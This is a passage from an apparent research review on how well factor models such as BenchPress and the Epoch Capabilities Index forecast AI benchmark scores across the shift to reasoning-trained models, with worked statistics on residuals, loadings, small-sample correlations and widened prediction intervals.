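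The closest case to a forecast across the training shift is BenchPress's prediction of DeepSeek-R1's scores. BenchPress had only 23 earlier models to learn from, and o1 was the only large reasoning model among them. Given five of R1's scores, its median error was 7.2 points, about 1.5 times the typical figure. The larger error may be partly due to the small amount of data.

Grouping the published errors by date and type of model helps tell these explanations apart. The table gives the median error for each group, in percentage points.

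| Target models | Number | One score revealed | Five scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, January to April 2025 | 6 | 10.3 | 6.0 |
| Other, January to April 2025 | 6 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning, May to November 2025 | 13 | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| Other, May to November 2025 | 2 | 10.8 | 5.9 |

In the first four months, reasoning models were harder to predict than other models from the same period, even though BenchPress had similar amounts of data on both groups. With five scores revealed, the reasoning model had the larger error in 35 of the 36 possible pairs of a reasoning and a non-reasoning model. The error fell to 4.7 points for later reasoning models, when the fitting data included many more of them.

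This pattern would appear if a training shift made forecasts worse until models of the new kind entered the data. But the groups are small, and several models are closely related, such as the three versions of GPT-4.1. The later reasoning models were still fairly hard to predict when only one score was revealed.

The penalty also looks modest, at about 1.5 points, largely because five of the new model's scores are revealed. If a new model does unusually well in mathematics, a few of its own results can show this, and the two-factor correction can adjust the other predictions. A forecaster with no scores from the new model could not make this adjustment.

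The test measures how well BenchPress predicts a new model's results on established benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos left out any score that BenchPress could not predict, which would include results on a benchmark that no earlier model had been tested on. Each of the 133 benchmarks also had scores for at least eight models by May 2026. Even a perfect result would therefore not show whether the factors can predict an ability that appears only with the new model, or one that no benchmark yet covers.

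### Old data and other sources of error

Prediction error varied about fortyfold between models. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos related the errors to features of the models and benchmarks, and tested the effect of removing parts of the data. Benchmarks were harder to predict when models' scores on them varied widely, when few models had taken them, or when no other benchmark correlated strongly with them. Removing all other benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, made no significant difference. The method apparently relies on statistical similarity between benchmarks, which can exist even when they test different subjects.

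Prediction errors were larger for weaker models, models with few known scores, and models with no close match among the others. Across the full matrix, reasoning models were easier to predict than other models, the reverse of the result for early 2025. By May 2026 they made up most of the matrix, so predictions for a typical reasoning model could draw on many similar models.

To measure the effect of old data, Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided the 84 models into thirds by release date. They used either the oldest or the middle third, plus three known scores from each of the newest models, to predict the newest models' remaining scores. Predictions based on the middle third had significantly lower errors (p = 0.002).

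Age and training method changed together in this experiment. The paper labels 6 of the 28 oldest models as reasoning models, along with 19 of the next 28 and nearly all of the newest third. The oldest models were also weaker. The result confirms that forecasters should be wary of old data, but it doesn't show how much of the harm to forecasts comes from the shift to reasoning training. A cleaner test would compare forecasts fitted to two sets of models from the same months, one with reasoning models and one without.

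### Forecasts from the Epoch Capabilities Index

The *Rosetta Stone* paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index includes a retrospective forecast across the same shift. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in the best models' capability as a forecaster could have done in September 2024. They deliberately chose an unfavourable date, just before reasoning models arrived. The straight line slightly underestimated progress over the following year, which they attribute to the rapid spread of those models. The forecast covers only the pace of progress, not which abilities improved.

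Ho and colleagues also tested how well the index predicts an outside measure, METR's task-length estimates. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with such estimates and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with 75% for the GPQA Diamond score alone. This is better evidence about unfamiliar tasks than recovering a hidden benchmark score, but they split the models at random rather than by date. Later models therefore helped to predict earlier ones, and because both measures rose steadily over time, the correlation would be higher.

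The longest forecast by Ho and colleagues extends to October 2028. On the paper's original scale, GPT-5 is at 2.65 and the best models have improved by 0.55 a year, which would take them to about 4.4. They translate this into tasks of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30. But if the unit in their published equation is minutes, as its value of about three hours for GPT-5 suggests, the equation gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks or 11 calendar weeks. Both figures depend on the link between the index and task length holding through three more years of changes in training.

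The index fits individual benchmarks less consistently than it fits the overall trend. It explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. Its errors are systematic, since Claude and Gemini models show opposite patterns on software repairs and image-based questions. A forecaster who knows which developer made a model could correct for this, as long as the developer's priorities stay the same.

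### ARC-AGI-3

Forecasts are especially difficult for a benchmark on which every current model scores close to zero. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive, game-like environments whose rules a model must discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (after the foundation rescored the results in April). That September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software through which a model interacts with the test.

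A forecaster in March could have combined the 0.50% with the trend in the Epoch index, which was rising by about 14 points a year, or 7 in six months. The forecaster would also have had to estimate how steeply ARC-AGI-3 scores rise with capability. Two older benchmarks suggest a slope between 0.08 (WeirdML) and 0.21 (the original ARC-AGI), which would have put the best score at only 0.9% to 2.1% by September.

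The March scores gave little evidence of whether either slope was right, because in the index equation a much steeper curve with a lower difficulty fits the best model's score equally well. The table compares two such curves.

| Slope | Difficulty, in points above the best March model | Model 5 points weaker | Best March model | Model 7 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 25.2 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |
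| 0.83 | 6.4 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 62% |

In March, the curves differed by less than 0.2 percentage points for the weaker model, a gap that measurement error could easily obscure. By September, they differed by 60 points. A factor model fitted in March could have predicted that ARC-AGI-3 scores would rise, but a forecast that reflected the uncertainty would have ranged from about 1% to more than 60%.

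Ho and colleagues had already described this problem in 2025. They thought their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the scores lay on the flat part of the curve. Overestimating difficulty makes forecasts too low, as in the upper row of the table.

The jump may reflect a steep curve, but developers may also have trained models on similar games, or the newer models may have gained an ability that older benchmarks don't measure. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The May 2026 BenchPress matrix can't be used to do so either, because it includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not ARC-AGI-3.

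### The forecasts compared

The errors in the following table come from different measures and tasks, so they can be compared only roughly. The last row is the illustrative calculation that uses the original ARC-AGI's slope, not a published forecast.

| Forecast | Data for fitting | Target | Training shift between them? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, larger models | 47 smaller base models | 30 larger base models | No | Lower than for compute-based forecasts |
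| Ruan and colleagues, agents | Weaker instruction-tuned models | GPT-4 and Claude 2 on agent tasks | No | Small, but only three scores |
| Ruan and colleagues, registered in advance | Models available by May 2024 | 20 newer models, to September 2024 | No | Small |
| Ho and colleagues, trend | Best models up to September 2024 | Highest capability over the next year | Yes | Slightly too low |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, hidden scores | All 84 models | Hidden scores of the same models | No | Median 4.6 points |
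| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, DeepSeek-R1 | 23 earlier models and five of R1's scores | R1's other scores | Yes, apart from o1 | Median 7.2 points |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, all later models | Earlier models and five of each target's scores | Other scores of 27 models from 2025 | Partly, for the earliest targets | Median 4.8 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 calculation | Best score in March 2026 and the index trend | Best score in September 2026 | None known | About 61 points too low |

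## Testing for a structural change and forecasting under one

Forecasters most need to recheck the old loadings just after a training shift, when only a handful of new models exist. Six models can be enough to show that mathematics scores have risen more than ability explains, but they are far too few to show whether a loading has changed or a second factor has appeared.

### Choosing the benchmarks

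The test starts with a fixed set of benchmarks that both old and new models have taken, and on which neither group scores close to the maximum. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, sets similar conditions for the benchmarks that link its older and newer models. It then puts both generations on one scale by holding the parameters of those benchmarks fixed. This assumes that the benchmarks still measure ability as they did before, which a test for structural change has to check.

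*A benchmark is a sensor* gives an illustrative calculation of how much precision a benchmark loses near its maximum score. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 corresponds to 161.6 ± 0.75 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while a score of 95% corresponds to 176 ± 4. The steepness of an S-shaped curve at a score of p is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. The same noise in the score therefore causes about five times as much uncertainty about capability at 95% as at 50%.

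If only some of a benchmark's questions are too easy, researchers can keep the rest. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates capability without the questions that its three most capable reference models all answer correctly. It fixes each question's difficulty and slope at values fitted to all the models together. To test for a shift, researchers should fit those values to the older models alone, because otherwise the new models influence the standard they are compared with. They should also leave the three reference models out of the comparison, because removing questions those models got right lowers their scores.

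### Running the same test on both groups

Old and new models need to be tested on the benchmarks under the same conditions. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, show how much the prompt alone can matter. They gave 15 open models the same questions under 16 prompts, combining four wordings with four orders of the answer options. They ran each prompt once with no worked examples and once with two.

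On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 percentage points higher than Qwen2-1.5B when the prompt contained no examples, but 16.6 points lower when it contained two. The layout of the examples explains much of this reversal. When Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns of a conversation, Llama's accuracy rose from 67% to 89%.

Li and Ni name a winner between two models only if the same model leads significantly in both settings. Across four benchmarks, 221 of 270 pairs of models met this condition, 16 reversed significantly and 33 were unresolved. Averaging the results from the two settings would have produced a winner for 15 of the 16 reversals.

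Their method applies to benchmark scores if researchers have every model's right and wrong answers to the same questions, with identical scoring and prompts fixed in advance. It doesn't apply to published score matrices, because their scores come from different prompts and testing software. It also compares pairs of models rather than loadings or numbers of factors. A team running its own tests could use it to compare a model with its reasoning-trained version.

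Researchers should group models by training method, not just by release date, because developers kept releasing models without reasoning training after September 2024.

### Residuals and loadings

The next step is to calculate residuals for the new models, using the intercepts and loadings of the older ones. In this invented example, mathematics has an intercept of 20 and a loading of 20 among older models. The new models' abilities are estimated from benchmarks in other skills, so a gain limited to mathematics can't raise the estimates.

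| New model | Ability | Expected mathematics score | Actual score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 54 | 56 | +2 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 58 | 67 | +9 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 62 | 66 | +4 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 66 | 74 | +8 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 70 | 75 | +5 |

The average residual is +6, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 9 if the old intercept and loading are accurate. Mathematics scores have therefore risen more than the other benchmarks would predict. Researchers should repeat this for each skill and keep the signs, because three residuals of +6 and three of −6 would also have an average absolute value of 6 but no overall shift.

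The loading is much harder to check. A straight line through the six new models has a slope of 19.7, almost the same as the old loading of 20, but its 95% interval runs from about 9.5 to 29.9. The new loading could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the old one. With the same scatter and spread of ability, narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side of the estimate would take nearly 70 models. With only six, failing to find a significant difference from the old loading is very weak evidence that the loading is stable.

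Leaving out one model at a time shows whether the result depends on a single model. Here the slope ranges from 17.2 to 22.5. This range is much narrower than the 95% interval because any two of these samples share at least four models, so it shouldn't be used in place of that interval.

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing thousands of samples of models with replacement and recalculating the slope for each sample. With six models, a sample contains only about four different ones on average, so bootstrap intervals are also unreliable for such a small group. If several models share a base model, researchers should draw whole families rather than individual models.

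Researchers should repeat the comparison after removing the effects of release date and size, since a factor can partly reflect either. However, if every model trained the old way came out before every model trained the new way, the data can't separate the effect of the new training from steady progress. Recent models trained the old way help because their release dates are similar to those of models trained the new way. Adjusting for size is often impossible for closed models, since their developers rarely publish model sizes.

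### Why four to eight models cannot settle the number of factors

The correlations between benchmarks determine whether scores reflect one factor or two, and in a small sample a single model can change those correlations greatly. Suppose two benchmarks rank n models in the same order. If the top model then falls to last place on one benchmark and the others each move up one, the rank correlation drops from 1 to 1 − 6 / (n + 1). The table also gives approximate 95% intervals for an ordinary correlation of 0.8.

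| Models | Rank correlation after one model falls to last | Interval around a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.70 to 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

With two benchmarks, a correlation of −0.20 means that the first component captures 60% of the variance in the ranks, down from 100%. So with only four models, one odd result can make a perfect general factor look like two nearly unrelated abilities. With 30 models, the first component would still capture 90% after one such result.

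*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the mean correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 among eight models to 0.73 among the next seven. For a single pair of benchmarks, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 40% of the time, and detecting such a fall with 80% probability would take about 56 models in each period. The means cover six pairs, but all six use the same models, so they add less information than six independent comparisons would.

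Noise can also lower a correlation without any change in the abilities. The textbook correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability is the share of the differences in its scores that would reappear if the measurement were repeated. For example, an observed correlation of 0.6 with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 becomes 0.95. But if the second reliability is estimated at 0.3 because the sample is small, the corrected correlation is 1.22, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

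Li and Ni therefore correct a correlation only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero. In their simulations with true reliabilities of 0.2, this rule prevented a correction in 94% of runs with 20 units and in 12% with 500. In a factor study, the units would be models. Scores based on hundreds of questions are usually more reliable than 0.2, but reliability falls when all the models score close to the maximum.

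### A four-axis version of the Epoch index

Fitting more factors would let a forecast account for a new model that gains much more in one skill than in another. The usual Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single capability score, which can't represent the difference between people and AI models. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A four-axis extension of the index, built in 2026, shows the drawbacks of fitting more factors.

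The extended version gives each model four abilities and includes nine groups of people as additional test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a loading on every ability. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each one:

- **Fluid Intelligence:** abstract and visual puzzles, such as ARC-AGI.
- **Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning:** GPQA, FrontierMath and questions about hazardous biology and chemistry.
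- **Agentic Capabilities:** long tasks, such as the software repairs in SWE-Bench Pro.
- **Legacy QA:** older question-answering tests, such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA.

Only 6% of the cells in the score matrix are filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fit such data equally well. Repeated fits from scratch produced two different sets of axes.

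They then added two assumptions. The first put the groups of people in a partial order, so that a domain expert, for example, is at least as good as a skilled generalist in every ability. With this assumption alone, the runs still produced two sets of axes. The second was that each new release in a model family would probably improve on the one before, unless the data indicated otherwise. With both assumptions, all the runs produced the same axes.

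The last column of the table shows how well each version predicted scores left out of the fit. It gives each version's total log probability for those scores minus the final version's, so a more negative number means worse predictions.

| Version | Sets of axes | Prediction of left-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1 | −1,000 |
| Three axes, both assumptions | 2 | −191 |
| Four axes, no assumptions | 2 | −107 |
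| Four axes, human ordering only | 2 | −109 |
| Four axes, both assumptions | 1 | 0 |

Four axes predicted left-out scores far better than one, even when the runs disagreed about what the axes were. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the factors are well determined. The comparison left out individual scores rather than later models, so it doesn't test whether four axes would have improved forecasts across a training shift. The researchers list a test on older snapshots of the data as future work.

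Even in the final version, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently from the other six, mainly on the agentic axis. They also placed 18 older or small models differently. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well. In the set of six, the leading models reached the level of a skilled generalist on agentic tasks around summer 2026 and were on course to pass committees of experts by mid-2027. The other four runs implied that models would soon pass every human group. They also put the best models below the average adult on Fluid Intelligence, while the six put them above.

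Estimates of Legacy QA are even less certain for current models. Nobody has run the eight benchmarks that most purely define it on any model released after mid-2024, and most of the models tested on them already scored about 90%. Current models' positions on this axis therefore come mostly from the assumption that new releases improve. If reasoning training had weakened these older skills, the index would probably still show progress. The researchers left the axis out of their forecasts and suggest running the old benchmarks on current models.

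### Recent models and direct tests

Another remedy is to give recent models more weight, but this reduces the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a forecaster has 40 models, ten from each of the last four half-years, and halves the weight with each half-year of age. The effective sample size is then about 26, and random error is about 23% higher than with equal weights. Weighting also can't help until some models trained the new way exist.

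A more flexible statistical method would be limited by the same shortage. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained a neural network on artificial tables to fill in missing values. On the BenchPress score matrix, the network outperformed a standard regression method when given 15 scores from each target model. But they tested it on held-out groups of models, not on later releases, and have not yet evaluated its uncertainty estimates.

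Direct tests of the target skill depend much less on old data. If a new model answers 60 of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. The 90% interval is about 16 points wide, compared with about 27 for a typical BenchPress prediction. About 36 random questions would match the BenchPress width without any correlations from older models. This takes little effort for short questions but a lot for software projects that each take days, and it requires a suitable test of the skill.

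Two studies of how to shorten benchmarks support choosing questions at random after a shift in the models being tested. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) took methods for choosing questions, fitted them on weaker models, and tested them on the strongest 30%. A plain random sample did better than all but one of the methods. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) found that methods fitted to older models' results did worse than random samples on newer models, and that its refinement of random sampling did better than both. Both studies estimate scores on a benchmark from some of its questions, so they are only indirect evidence about predicting scores on one benchmark from another.

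A forecaster who can't test everything has to choose which scores to measure. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* rates the reliability of each prediction, partly by how much different methods disagree. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable. But it learnt how to rate predictions from hidden scores in the same matrix. If a change in training led all the methods to make the same mistake, their predictions would still agree.

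### Prediction intervals that allow for a shift

When direct tests are impossible, a forecaster can widen the interval. An ordinary prediction interval covers the scatter among models like those in the data. A future training shift adds an error common to all the new models. If the two errors are independent, they combine as follows:

**total error = √(ordinary error² + shift error²)**

In an invented example, the forecast is a score of 70%, with an ordinary error of 6 points (one standard deviation). Similar forecasts were 9 points too high after one past shift and 7 points too low after another, so the typical shift error is √((9² + 7²) / 2), or about 8 points. The total error is then √(6² + 8²) = 10 points. The next table uses normal distributions centred on 70% and also covers a 30% chance of a shift before the target date.

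| Assumption | 95% interval | Chance of scoring above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 58% to 82% | 5% |
| 30% chance of a shift | 55% to 85% | 8% |
| Certain shift | 50% to 90% | 16% |

The wider interval is less precise, but it can matter for safety decisions. If a regulator requires extra safeguards above 80%, the chance that the model will need them triples when a shift is certain.

Averaging over many new models reduces the ordinary error but not the shift error. With ten independent models, the ordinary error would be 6 / √10, or 1.9 points, but the shift error would still be 8, so the total would be √(1.9² + 8²), or 8.2.

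The size of the shift error is very uncertain. If shift errors are normally distributed around zero, two past errors of 9 and 7 points are compatible with a standard deviation from about 4 to 51 points. A forecaster therefore has to choose the standard deviation largely by judgement, and should report it separately so that others can substitute their own.

A few test results from new models can greatly reduce this uncertainty. In the earlier example, mathematics scores for six new models averaged 6 points higher than expected. A forecaster could add 6 points to the old forecast for a seventh model trained the same way. The standard error of that adjustment is only about 1.1 points.
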